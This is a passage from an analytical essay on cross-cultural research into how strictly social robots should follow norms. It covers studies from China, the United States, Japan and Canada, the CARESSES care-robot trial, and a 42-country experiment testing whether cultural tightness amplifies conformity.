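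The dinner scenario produced by far the largest difference, with nationality accounting for 39% of the variation in how participants rated the robot doing nothing. But Li and colleagues attribute this to allergies being less common in Asia, where people also take them less seriously. If a Chinese participant pictured a mild rash and an American pictured a guest who couldn't breathe, they were weighing table manners against different dangers. Both groups gave their highest rating to a third option, in which the robot quietly tells only the owner.

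The groceries scenario goes against the prediction. Americans were more insistent that the robot should ask before using stored information, so the people from the looser country had the stricter view of data security. The sixth scenario, in which an investigator asks the robot for evidence about an accident, is less clear. Judging by the published averages, Chinese participants appear somewhat more in favour of the robot always telling the truth, at about 5.0 against 4.3 for Americans. That could count as strictness about honesty, but the Chinese participants were less strict than Americans about honesty over an outfit.

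Li and colleagues concluded that Chinese participants saw the robot as fairly autonomous and free to make decisions, while Americans saw it as a machine that should obey its owner and follow predefined rules. This is almost the opposite of what a designer would expect from the two countries' tightness scores. People who live with strict norms might still want a robot to use its judgement.

The scenarios also show that the first proposal, that robots should comply more strictly in tight places, is incomplete. Here, complying with one norm means breaking another. If people in a tight country mind all breaches more, the downside of complying, *b*, rises along with *c*. As with the robot vacuum and the broken glass, the robot can't decide whether to knock just by being stricter in general.

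### How much depends on the country

Details of the situation mattered more than nationality in both scenarios that Li and colleagues cite as evidence of tightness. Nationality accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings of barging into the bathroom. The type of emergency accounted for about 10%, since people were readier to accept it for a fire than for a burst pipe. In ratings of keeping right in the hallway, nationality accounted for about 4% of the variation, and whether the other person was elderly, disabled or a healthy adult accounted for about 7%. Being able to recognise a fire or a frail person would therefore help a robot more than having only information about which country it is in.

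Who asked the robot for its opinion also affected Chinese participants' ratings, but made no significant difference among Americans. Chinese participants rated an honest opinion on an outfit at 5.61 when a stranger had asked for it, but at about 4.2 when the owner or the owner's friend had. A single "Chinese" setting for honesty would therefore be too cautious with strangers or too blunt with the owner and the owner's friends, while a single American setting might work for all three.

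The ratings also allow a small check on whether people agree more in China, the tighter country. The number of respondents a designer needs for a given precision is proportional to the variance of their answers. Averaged over the ten actions in the table, the variance was 2.84 in China and 2.94 in the United States, so a designer would need only about 4% fewer respondents in China. For individual actions, people in China can agree much less than Americans do. Nearly all American participants rejected doing nothing about the allergy, while Chinese participants were divided, so a designer would need more than three times as many respondents in China for the same precision.

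### Why two countries are not enough

Even where the Chinese and American answers differ as tightness predicts, the survey can't show that tightness is the reason, because it covers only two countries. A straight line relating tightness scores to average ratings for knocking would fit both countries perfectly, but so would one that used collectivism, the participants' average age or the share of homes with robots instead of tightness. Even an irrelevant property, such as the length of the country's name, would have an even chance of predicting the direction of the difference. Surveying more people in each country would make the averages more precise, but there would still be only two countries to compare.

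Differences other than tightness could also explain these results. The two samples differed in age, sex and language. Li and colleagues describe China as a "face" culture, in which a person's worth depends on other people's regard, and the United States as a "dignity" culture, in which it does not. This distinction explains the preference for tact at least as well as tightness does. Attitudes to machines may differ too. A survey of 1,659 people found East Asians more open to companionship with chatbots, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*.

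Researchers could better separate the effects of tightness and collectivism by adding countries where the two don't go together, such as tight but individualist Germany and loose but collectivist Brazil. Tightness would become a more plausible explanation if Germans agreed with the Chinese about knocking, and collectivism would if Brazilians did. Four countries would still be a small sample, but they could rule out some explanations. Researchers could also compare people from tight and loose provinces within China, where language and many other things vary less than between countries.

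### Japan and the United States: similar blame, different norms

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, separated what people think a robot is allowed to do from how much they blame it afterwards. They expected norms to differ between Japan and the United States because norms are products of culture, but they expected blame to follow the same pattern in both countries because it depends on how people reason about causes and intentions.

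Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine that would kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot could save them by switching the train to a side track, where it would kill one other miner. Participants first said whether switching the train would be morally permissible. After learning what the repairman or robot had decided, they used a slider to rate how much blame he or it deserved, from none to the most possible.

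The first experiment had 503 Japanese participants, and the researchers compared their answers with those from an earlier American study. The second ran in both countries at once, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants in the analysis. It used a harsher version of the dilemma, in which saving four miners meant opening a chute and dropping another miner to his death.

| Share who called the sacrifice permissible | For a human | For a robot |
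|---|---|---|
| Side track, Japan | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| Side track, United States (earlier study) | 65.4% | 73.5% |
| Chute, Japan | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Chute, United States | 56.8% | 54.8% |

In the second experiment, Japanese participants were more likely to forbid a human than a robot to do the same thing, while Americans applied nearly the same standard to both. The first experiment did not show this difference between the countries, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that the gap between norms for people and norms for robots can vary by country. A designer could not simply make a robot follow norms as strictly as Japanese people expect of one another.

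Blame followed the same pattern in both countries. When the agent opened the chute, people blamed the human and the robot about equally (41.2 and 42.4). When it did nothing and let the four miners die, they blamed the robot more than the human (23.7 against 14.3). This gap was not significant among Americans alone. But among participants who had called opening the chute permissible, and so had more reason to object to inaction, it was just under 17 points in each country. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people understand and forgive a human's hesitation, but find it harder to put themselves in the robot's place.

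Japan is the tighter country, with a score of 8.6, yet Japanese participants assigned less blame overall (26.6 against 36.5). This is weak evidence against the idea that people in tight countries react more harshly. People disagree about the right choice in such a dilemma, whereas most everyday breaches are clearer. The samples also differed, with Japanese students averaging 21 years old and American online workers averaging 37. As with the Chinese preference for knocking, comparing only two countries leaves many possible explanations for the difference.

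The experiments also suggest that a designer who wants to know about chimes should ask whether the robot may chime and how serious it would be if it did, rather than how much the robot would be to blame. Some participants refused to judge the robot morally, for instance because it was only a machine or because its programmers were responsible. In the second experiment, 23.8% of Americans and 16.7% of Japanese gave such reasons when explaining their blame ratings. Only 4.6% in either country did so when explaining what was permissible.

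### A robot that cheats

The miners and the household robots existed only in written scenarios. In *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a study at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Lawrence (2023) examined how people react when a real robot breaks social norms in front of them. Sixty-two people took turns with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, in a scavenger hunt. They believed they would earn $2 for every object they found. They also believed the robot was acting on its own, but hidden operators were partly controlling it.

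For half of the participants, the robot behaved well. For the others, it committed four breaches:

- It rammed two boxes marked as fragile, which also carried a note asking people not to move them.
- It kept searching after its time had run out, using up half of the participant's turn.
- It made a loud noise on finding an object, although the participant had heard that researchers nearby needed quiet.
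- It took a cup from the participant's collection, which cost the participant a point and, supposedly, $2.

Afterwards, the participants rated the robot and the game. Lawrence excluded two people because of technical problems.

| Measure (possible range) | Well-behaved robot | Norm-breaking robot | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
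| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.18 |

The difference in discomfort is the most convincing. Lawrence compared the groups on six scales, two of which the table omits, and only the difference in discomfort would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. The difference in competence could easily be due to chance, although the abstract of a later journal version, *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025), lists it among the effects.

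Participants may have trusted the norm-breaking robot less and enjoyed the game less partly because they lost unfairly, not only because the robot broke norms. The well-behaved robot could find at most three of its five objects, so its opponents usually won, whereas the norm-breaking robot often won by one object. Participants said that the stolen cup and the lost time bothered them most, and these were the two breaches that directly harmed them.

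Of everything in these studies, the loud noise is most like a chime in a reading room. It did not put the participant at a disadvantage in the game. People still rated it as fairly severe, significantly above the midpoint of the scale, but on average it did not bother them much, and some found it funny. Library users might likewise call a chime clearly wrong without being very upset by it. Or they might be less amused, since they would be trying to read and could hear the chime many times a day.

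Laughter could also mislead a robot that learns from reactions. The norm-breaking robot drew more anger and surprise than the well-behaved one, but also significantly more amusement. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot. Those whose robot cheated, cursed or insulted them reacted strongly, but only cheating made them talk to it more. A robot that counted only spoken complaints would have learned that cheating was wrong, but not that cursing and insults were.

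### Does lenience towards people extend to robots?

The Waterloo experiment compared a badly behaved robot with a well-behaved one, so it doesn't show whether people would have been harder on a human who did the same things. Studies that compare robots with humans disagree. Komatsu and colleagues found that people blamed a robot more than a human for standing by, but *Good Robot, Bad Robot* found that customers judged human staff more harshly than robots for breaking norms. The paper's explanation is that customers see human employees as members of their own group and so feel more let down by them. Customers also gave human staff more credit than robots for behaving well.

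Lawrence reviews other mixed results. In one study, people compensated more when a human came too close than when a robot did. In another, a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors provoked strong reactions, and people rated it as less warm and less competent than a human who cheated. So there is probably no fixed adjustment for predicting how serious a breach will seem in a robot from how serious it seems in a human. The difference seems to depend on the act and on what people expect of the robot.

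How much people forgive a robot also depends on the setting. Merdin-Uygur and Öztürkcan (2025), in *From cafés to clinics*, had 402 people interact with a healthcare or food-service bot that failed because someone interrupted it. People tolerated the failure less in healthcare. A designer who tested a robot's manners in a café would probably overestimate how much people on a hospital ward would forgive.

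This matters for the first proposal because tight and loose countries could differ in how they judge people without differing in how they judge robots. Suppose library users in Singapore mind a neighbour's ringtone twice as much as those in the Netherlands do. If both groups make allowances for machines, neither might mind a robot's chime, and robots in both countries could use the same settings. If Singaporeans expect a machine their library has paid for to be flawless, the gap could instead be larger for chimes than for ringtones. To find out, researchers would need to compare reactions to the same breach by humans and by robots in several tight and several loose countries.

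No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *Cultural Compass* (2026) notes that research on language models and social norms has focused on norms between people and left out how users expect the AI to follow norms. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) compares Germany and Japan, but both are fairly tight, so the comparison is poorly suited to isolating the effect of tightness.

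In 2025, Guan and colleagues compared cultural tightness with the number of industrial robots per worker. Tighter countries had more robots per worker when national wealth was held constant, and so did tighter US states and Chinese provinces. These results concern how readily factories adopt robots. People in a country with many factory robots could still be intolerant of a robot that chimes in a library.

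The closest test is probably by Sui, Shen and Zhou, in *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services*. Using more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, they found that tightness made people less keen on AI services with human-like features. They traced this to greater anxiety about social interaction where norms were tight. The effect appeared in public settings but not in private ones. They measured preferences for a kind of service, not reactions to a broken norm, so the result does not support a higher *c* in tight countries, though it might influence how a robot looks and speaks. A library robot for Singapore could perhaps do without a face and a chatty voice, but the result gives the same company no reason to change its home robot.

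## Culture-aware care robots: a precedent for setting behaviour from group-level data

Robot makers do not seem to have used tightness scores yet, but researchers in Europe and Japan have built care robots that start from information about a person's cultural group. Their project, CARESSES (Culturally Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support), began in 2017 and led to a trial in care homes. Its designers faced the problem of how a robot should use a generalisation about millions of people when it meets one of them, which tightness scores would also raise.

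### Greeting Mrs Christou

*Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) explains its aims through short scenarios written by experts in transcultural nursing. In one, the robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. It greets her by name and hugs her, and she hugs it back. The robot then asks whether it should call her Kyria Maria ("Kyria" is Greek for "Mrs"). She says yes, because that is how people address an older woman in Cyprus.

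The robot bases its question on group-level information. It starts by assuming that Greek Cypriot culture is much like that of Greece, where people respect hierarchy, so an older woman may like a respectful title. It checks this guess with Mrs Christou and can then rely on her answer. But the robot hugs her without asking, so a resident who disliked hugs would get one before she could object.

Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), in *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, describe how the CARESSES robots store such guesses. Each statement about a group has a probability, and a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities that change as evidence arrives) connects it to the same statement about an individual. What the person says or does then changes the probability for that individual. The designers expect a robot that starts with group knowledge to learn about a person faster than one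 that starts with none.

Suppose the robot is 80% sure that Mrs Christou wants the Greek title, and that it mishears one answer in ten. If it hears a no, its confidence falls to 31% (0.08 / 0.26), and a second no brings it down to about 5%. The robot can therefore correct a wrong guess about one person quickly, provided that it asks and the person answers.

### From a national score to a distance

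*A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, from the same project, shows how facts about a person's background can set a number in the robot's software. Its main example is how far from a person the robot should stop to talk.

Gender and nationality are categories, education levels are ranks, and age and income are quantities, so the software can't average these facts directly. It first converts each one into degrees of membership in named groups, from 0 to 1. A 62-year-old might count as 0.7 "adult" and 0.3 "elderly". A single rule can then combine several facts.

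For nationality, the designers used social psychologist Geert Hofstede's individualism score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high in countries where people prefer to look after only themselves and their immediate families. The scale has no set boundary between "low" and "high", so the designers ran a clustering algorithm on the scores of 110 countries. It found two clusters, and a country between them belongs partly to each.

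The designers then wrote two rules in words, based on earlier research:

- If individualism is low, the distance is close.
- If individualism is high, the distance is far.

"Close" and "far" are also overlapping groups, covering distances from 45 to 120 cm. Each group is a shape on a graph, which the software cuts off at the height matching the country's membership in the corresponding cluster. The software then merges the two cut shapes and uses the centre of the combined area as the robot's distance. The more a country belongs to the high cluster, the more of the "far" shape remains and the farther away the robot stops.

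A second version adds gender, with rules that give men more space than women.

| User's background | Individualism score | Distance from score alone | Distance for a woman | Distance for a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries (average) | 38 | 69.9 cm | 63.6 cm | 87.5 cm |
| Germany | 67 | 100.7 cm | 84.7 cm | 109.3 cm |

The designers say that the distances based on the score alone agree with an experiment in which people placed a small robot where they would want it for a conversation. The Germans in that experiment chose about 85 cm and the Arabs about 65 cm, so the software gets the direction of the difference right but overstates its size by about half, at 31 cm instead of 20 cm. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, list only 12 German and 12 Arab participants in each of the experiment's two parts, and warn that low statistical power limits what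 designers can conclude from research on culture and robots.

The distances in the table are more precise than the evidence behind them. The designers knew from earlier research that men and people in individualistic countries tend to keep larger distances, but not which difference is bigger. In the software, gender changes the distance by about 24 cm and nationality by about 21 cm, so an Arab man gets slightly more space than a German woman. This ordering comes from the rules and shapes the designers chose.

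The individualism score is a national figure, so the robot would start at the same distance from every German woman. Gender is specific to the person, and a designer could add other personal details, such as age.

### The care-home trial

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the project's software on Pepper robots in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Thirty-three residents, with an average age of 82, completed the trial. Fifteen identified mainly with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and three with Japanese culture. The researchers randomly assigned them to a robot with cultural settings, a comparison robot or their usual care. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, and did not know which version they had.

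The robot with cultural settings loaded information about English, Indian or Japanese culture before it met the resident. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War. The comparison robot guessed, so it might bow to the same person and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both versions adapted to what the resident had told them.

| Group | Residents | Emotional wellbeing before (0–100) | Emotional wellbeing after | Perceived cultural competence after two weeks (0–28) |
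|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with cultural settings | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | 22.4 |
| Comparison robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 21.3 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | – |

Emotional wellbeing changed significantly more favourably with the culturally adapted robot than with usual care (*p* = 0.019). Most of the difference comes from the 15-point fall among residents without a robot. The researchers suggest that some of these residents may have been unhappy that others got one. They compared the two groups on 12 measures, so one result at this significance level is weak evidence. They found no significant effect on loneliness or physical health.

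The comparison between the two robots tests whether cultural settings help, and Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significant difference. Residents rated the culturally adapted robot about one point higher for cultural competence, but ratings within each group varied by more than that (standard deviations of 2.9 and 4.0). With only 23 residents using robots, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

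Even a much larger trial of the same two robots would not isolate the effect of the cultural settings, because the comparison robot also had less knowledge and couldn't apply what it learned about one topic to related ones. A better test would give both robots the same knowledge and ability to learn, and vary only their first guesses. A robot that asked residents how they liked to be greeted would also be worth including, because a random bow is easy to improve on.

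The trial did not test the fuzzy-logic distances either. Each robot started within three feet of the resident, who could then say how close it should stay. For safety, it did not move from that position during the session.

### Putting a tightness score through the same steps

A designer could replace individualism with tightness and distance with strictness. The software would divide countries into a loose cluster and a tight one. Two rules would then set *c*, the penalty for breaking a norm, low for the loose cluster and high for the tight one.

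Suppose a care-home robot offers residents water in the afternoon and comes to a half-closed door. It estimates a 15% chance that going in would break a norm, and leaving without offering a drink does 1 unit of harm. The designer sets *c* at 4 for a completely loose country and 10 for a completely tight one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the software takes a weighted average of these two values instead of the centre of an area.

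| Country | Membership in the loose and tight clusters (invented) | Cost *c* | Robot stays out if it is more than | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 | 22% sure | Goes in |
| Singapore | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 | 11% sure | Stays out |

The calculation produces a result even if the rules behind it are false. A small experiment gave the designers some support for their rule about distance. On strictness, however, the 90-society survey found that Singaporeans and Dutch people disapprove of everyday behaviours about equally, which doesn't support a higher *c* in Singapore.

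Recchiuto and Sgorbissa themselves doubt that a few numbers can describe a culture. They point out that Italians, Indians and Swedes imagine different things when they hear the word "wedding", and that a robot could not learn what those things are from any set of scores on Hofstede's scales. A tightness score is only one number, and could at most indicate how much a mistake over Mrs Christou's title would matter. The robot would need other knowledge to come up with "Kyria Maria".

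It is also unclear whose score the robot should use. Conversational distance mostly concerns the robot and one person, so a personal profile makes sense. But everyone in the care home, including staff, may share a norm about half-closed doors. If Mrs Christou lives in an English home with residents from several countries, neither a Cypriot nor a British score describes that group.

The biggest difference is in how people discover mistakes. If the robot stops too close to a German woman or too far away, she can move or tell it to move, and the robot can measure the distance she prefers. This is harder for a resident who can't move or is too polite to complain, but she can at least see the mistake.

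Residents often notice when a robot is too lenient but not when it is too strict. If the Dutch robot walks in on someone who is getting dressed, that person will probably complain. If the Singaporean robot stays out, the resident may go without a drink and never know that it came to her door, and the staff may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the robot is working well. A robot that adjusted *c* only in response to complaints would become stricter over time and never more lenient, so it would not correct a starting value that was too high.

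The designer could have the robot record every task it gives up because of a possible norm, and ask staff to review the list each week. The robot could also ask more questions. Bruno and colleagues suggest that cultural information could add a step to a robot's plan, such as a question before it acts, as their robot does with a Japanese resident. At the half-closed door, the robot could knock and ask whether the resident would like some water. A high tightness score would then lead the robot to ask more often instead of doing less, and the designer could tell from the answers whether the score was useful.

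### Do group defaults stereotype people?

*Towards culturally robust robots* (Šabanović, Bennett and Lee, 2014) raised an early objection to this kind of design. It criticised roboticists for treating culture as a fixed set of national traits, which can build stereotypes into software. Mrs Christou has lived in Britain for 55 years, and a robot that treats her mainly as a Greek Cypriot may misjudge her in ways she finds tiresome or insulting.

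The CARESSES designers acknowledge the danger. Bruno and colleagues want the robot to treat a person's national culture only as a hint, and to revise its assumptions as it learns more about them. Recchiuto and Sgorbissa reply that probabilities allow for people who differ from their group, and that programmers often build their own culture into systems they believe are neutral. The second point is probably the better one, since a robot without cultural settings still has to greet people in some way, and its default will suit some of them better than others.

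The reply works better for repeated mistakes than for the first one. If 80% of older Greek Cypriot women like the title, the robot starts out wrong about one in five. Those women have to correct it, and may have to do so again with every new machine that uses the same default. Learning can also bring back group assumptions. If an English resident in the trial said he liked sumo, the culturally adapted robot would guess that he might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture too.

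Other critics doubt that better probabilities would be enough. In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri treat culture as emergent and conclude that designers can't explicitly program cultural behaviour into a robot. *Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?* argues that two methods roboticists use to store and reason about knowledge are inadequate for representing culture. If so, the statements in the robot's memory may be as much of a problem as the probabilities attached to them. For instance, "Older women like a respectful title" leaves out who is speaking and in what tone.

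Despite these arguments, the robot still has to choose a first greeting. Asking people about themselves avoids some of the difficulty. Residents in the trial said which culture they mainly identified with, and a refugee or stateless person could answer that question as well as anyone else. Most residents could also say whether the robot may come in when the door is half closed, even if few could say what *c* should be.

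## The 42-country experiment: should robots comply more strictly where norms are tight?

Few care-home residents could give a value for *c*, which measures how bad a breach is, so a designer might base it on the country's tightness score instead. The reasoning is that people in tight countries mind breaches more, so a breach is worse there and the robot should comply on weaker evidence. The conclusion follows if people in tight countries do mind breaches more. That claim needs evidence, and two large cross-national studies come close to testing it.

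### What one multiplier does to every norm

The numbers in this example are invented. As before, the robot complies when *p* × *c* is larger than *g*, its gain from ignoring the norm (called *b* in the earlier examples). With *g* = 1 and *c* = 2, it complies only if it is more than 50% sure that the norm applies. If *c* rises to 10, the threshold falls to 10%.

That would be right for a norm that local people take five times as seriously. But a national score can't pick out which norm that is, so the designer has to multiply every *c* by five. For a library robot with *g* = 1 throughout, the result might look like this:

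| Possible norm | *p* | *c* | *p* × *c* | Robot | After multiplying *c* by 5 | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No photographs of readers | 0.90 | 20 | 18 | Complies | 90 | Complies |
| No chimes in the reading room | 0.80 | 4 | 3.2 | Complies | 16 | Complies |
| No waiting beside someone who is browsing | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 | Ignores | 3.0 | Complies |
| No passing between two people who are talking | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | Ignores | 2.5 | Complies |
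| No taking the lift while a visitor waits | 0.15 | 2 | 0.3 | Ignores | 1.5 | Complies |

The multiplier makes no difference to photographs or chimes, because the robot would comply anyway. It changes the robot's behaviour only where *p* × *c* lies between *g*/5 and *g*, which mostly means norms that are weak, doubtful or both. Here the robot gives up 3 units of gain to comply with three norms, although the expected number that apply is only 0.70 (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15). If people really do mind breaches five times as much, complying avoids 7 units of expected harm, more than the 3 it gives up, but it avoids only 1.4 if they mind them no more than people elsewhere.

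A robot that learns norms by watching people may list many doubtful ones. In *Reading the Room*, the researchers gave the established members of a debating community idiosyncratic habits, such as using a made-up word, alongside the one norm they enforced. Newcomers copied the habits even when the researchers penalised them for it, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. If a library robot noticed that librarians always walk to the left of a pillar and assigned a 15% chance to this being a rule, the multiplier would make it always go left.

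The compliance rule has a published precedent. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated agents that gather apples while learning the local norms, such as a ban on picking apples in someone else's territory. For each possible norm, the agent's planning goal includes a penalty equal to the norm's probability times the cost of breaking it. Calculating this over every combination of norms is impractical, so they also tried a shortcut in which the agent complies with any norm whose probability passes a fixed threshold. They suggest this suits norms that are costly to break. A designer who lowered the threshold for tight countries would have the same problem as with the multiplier, and the robot would no longer distinguish photographs from lifts at all.

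Some of the doubt in *p* is about the situation rather than the norm. The robot may know that the library forbids chimes near readers but be unsure whether anyone is sitting behind the next shelf. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) avoids this problem by stating norms in terms of what the agent believes. If the rule is "Do not chime if you believe a reader is nearby", the robot can be certain whether it is breaking it. It will still disturb people if its beliefs are wrong, but fixing that requires better sensors rather than a tightness score.

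The rule also lets a robot break any norm if the gain is large enough. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a speeding fine, which a driver in enough of a hurry may choose to pay, with the duty to keep a confidence. Someone who takes that duty seriously doesn't weigh it against a business deal, although they might break it to prevent serious harm. Multiplying *c* by five makes the robot less likely to break a norm, but a large enough *g* still outweighs it. If a care home wants its robot never to film residents in the bathroom to finish a task, the designer should remove that option from the robot's choices in both loose and tight countries.

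### Do people in tight countries respond more to norms?

In *Norm Dynamics*, Gelfand and colleagues cite studies in which people in tight cultures acted more in line with norms than with their personal values. But they also cite a study in which people in countries with very strict norms were more likely to lie to the maximum extent, perhaps because they did not distinguish small violations from large ones. A robot could also fail to distinguish them if its penalties were capped. With a cap of 20, for example, multiplying penalties by five would make chiming exactly as bad as photographing readers.

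Most of this research compares how people already behave. Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, used an experiment instead. They took data from an online study of climate attitudes in 63 countries and kept the 42 that had a tightness score, which left 16,089 people. About a quarter of them, the control group, read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The others each received one of three messages about norms:

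- **Work-Together:** a flyer on which they read that most people were trying to reduce their carbon footprint, with an invitation to join in.
- **Dynamic Norm:** a text about the growing number of people who worry about climate change and act on it.
- **Pluralistic Ignorance:** a question about what share of people in their country consider climate change a global emergency, followed by the real share. (The name is the psychologists' term for misjudging what other people think.)

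The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, their belief in the seriousness of climate change and their support for nine policies. They also chose whether to share a climate message on social media. In addition, they could work through up to eight pages of a tedious number-sorting task, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page they completed accurately enough.

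Acierno and colleagues predicted in advance that the messages would have larger effects in tighter countries. They tested this prediction twelve times, once for each combination of three messages and four outcomes. The table shows how much each message's effect changed with each extra point of tightness, after adjustment for age, income, politics and other differences. An asterisk marks a *p*-value below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests.

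| Message | Belief (0–100) | Policy support (0–100) | Willing to share (0–1) | Trees (0–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-Together | +4.91* | +2.37 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| Dynamic Norm | −0.21 | −1.74 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Pluralistic Ignorance | −5.39* | −4.67* | −0.03 | −0.59 |

Only one of the twelve results supports the prediction, and two significantly contradict it. Learning what share of their compatriots were actually worried raised people's belief by 2.3 points in loose countries (one standard deviation below the average tightness) and had no clear effect in tight ones. Acierno and colleagues suggest that people in loose countries may know less about what others think, so the information is newer to them.

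None of the three results remains statistically significant after a standard correction for twelve tests, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.004 (0.05 / 12). All three *p*-values are well above that. The effects are also smaller than they look, because they are given per full point of tightness, and the published estimates imply that the countries' scores have a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a point. Even the largest effect in the table amounts to a difference of about 1.3 points out of 100 between an average country and one that is a standard deviation tighter.

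A lack of significant results can mean only that a study was too small, so the researchers calculated how much better the data fit a model in which tightness makes no difference. That model fit better in all twelve cases, by factors of 3 to 85. The support was weakest for sharing on social media, where all three factors were between 3 and 3.5. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a different tightness measure, based on how much people's answers vary within each country, and again found no sign that tight countries respond more.

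The biggest weakness of the test is that the messages had little effect anywhere, which left little for tightness to amplify. None of them significantly raised belief overall, and the Work-Together flyer reduced the number of trees by about a third of a tree per person. Sharing on social media is the most informative outcome because the Dynamic Norm message raised it by 7 percentage points. By my calculation from the published interval, one standard deviation of tightness changed that effect by between −2 and +3 points, so tightness could still amplify it modestly but not come close to doubling it.

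Climate change is also an unusual subject because it is global and politically divisive, and participants may care less about what a whole nation thinks than about what the people around them think. Acierno and colleagues note that people conform more to groups that matter in the situation, such as coworkers. The messages also conveyed little disapproval, and people in tight cultures may be especially sensitive to disapproval. A reading-room sign asking visitors to silence their phones, with a librarian looking on, could work better in Singapore than in the Netherlands even though the climate messages did not work better in tight countries.

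The experiment tested people, not robots, so it bears only indirectly on the first proposal. *Towards a computational model of social norms* predicts that people from tight cultures comply more. A designer who relied on this prediction might make a robot stricter to match the people around it, or expect visitors to obey its requests to clear the aisle. Given the experiment's results, the designer would need local evidence to justify either. But the experiment did not measure how much people mind a breach of a norm, which is what *c* represents.

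### How people think others should respond to a breach

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked about this more directly in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*. They surveyed 22,863 people, about four-fifths of them students. Participants read or watched ten scenarios, including someone singing in a library, sleeping in a restaurant or using up a shared resource. They rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and how appropriate it would be to respond by making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding them in future or doing nothing.

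The participants also answered the six tightness statements from the 33-nation study, and Acierno and colleagues took their tightness scores from these answers. Eriksson and colleagues corrected the answers for response habits much as the 2011 study did, and this correction may have distorted the correlations below too.

| Response | Average appropriateness (0–5) | Correlation with tightness | 95% interval |
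|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | −0.30 | −0.48 to −0.08 |
| Angry remark | 2.61 | −0.05 | −0.29 to 0.17 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | −0.16 | −0.41 to 0.09 |
| Avoiding the person | 2.02 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.69 |

This is the best support so far for a higher *c* in tight countries, where people are more accepting of physical confrontation and avoidance and less accepting of doing nothing. However, the figures for physical confrontation come from two scenarios, in which someone confronts a person who has used up a shared resource or attacks a man who has insulted his mother. Few readers would react to a chime that way. An angry remark is much more likely, and tightness does not predict how appropriate people find it.

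Avoidance may matter more for robots. If a few badly timed chimes make readers in a tight country stop using the robot for good, the library has wasted its money, and the robot may never receive a complaint. But tightness accounts for only about 14% of the variation between countries in how appropriate people find avoidance (0.37 squared). Physical confrontation correlates more strongly with median income (−0.67) and gender equality (−0.72) than with tightness. These national characteristics are correlated with one another, so we can't tell from the survey which of them, if any, is responsible.

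In all 57 countries, the worse people thought a behaviour was, the more appropriate they tended to consider an angry remark. Across the ten scenarios, the average correlation between the appropriateness of the behaviour and of the remark was −0.77. This supports setting *c* separately for each norm, for instance with Malle's scale from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", before adjusting for the country.

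National data may be more useful for interpreting reactions than for setting penalties. Countries that favoured gossip as a response to someone using up a shared resource also favoured it for the other breaches, and cities within a country differed much less than countries did. So a designer could reasonably use a country's results to decide what kind of feedback the robot should look for. People in richer countries tend to prefer gossip, so a robot there that listens for angry remarks may detect nothing while visitors complain to one another in the café, and the staff would be a better source of feedback.

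Even then, the reaction depends on who is involved. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) followed 257 people and recorded 1,507 norm violations from their everyday lives. People were more likely to confront an offender when they had more power and when they were the victims themselves. They were more likely to gossip when they had less power and when the violation was severe. A ward manager might tell a robot's operator that it is too loud, while a patient might mention it only to the person in the next bed. If the robot counted only confrontations, it could mistake a severe breach for a minor one.

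### Tolerating variation and varying

The first proposal also recommends more tolerance in loose places. This could mean that the robot accepts a wider range of behaviour from people, or that its own behaviour is allowed to vary more. A designer can adopt either without the other, and the case for accepting variation in people is much stronger.

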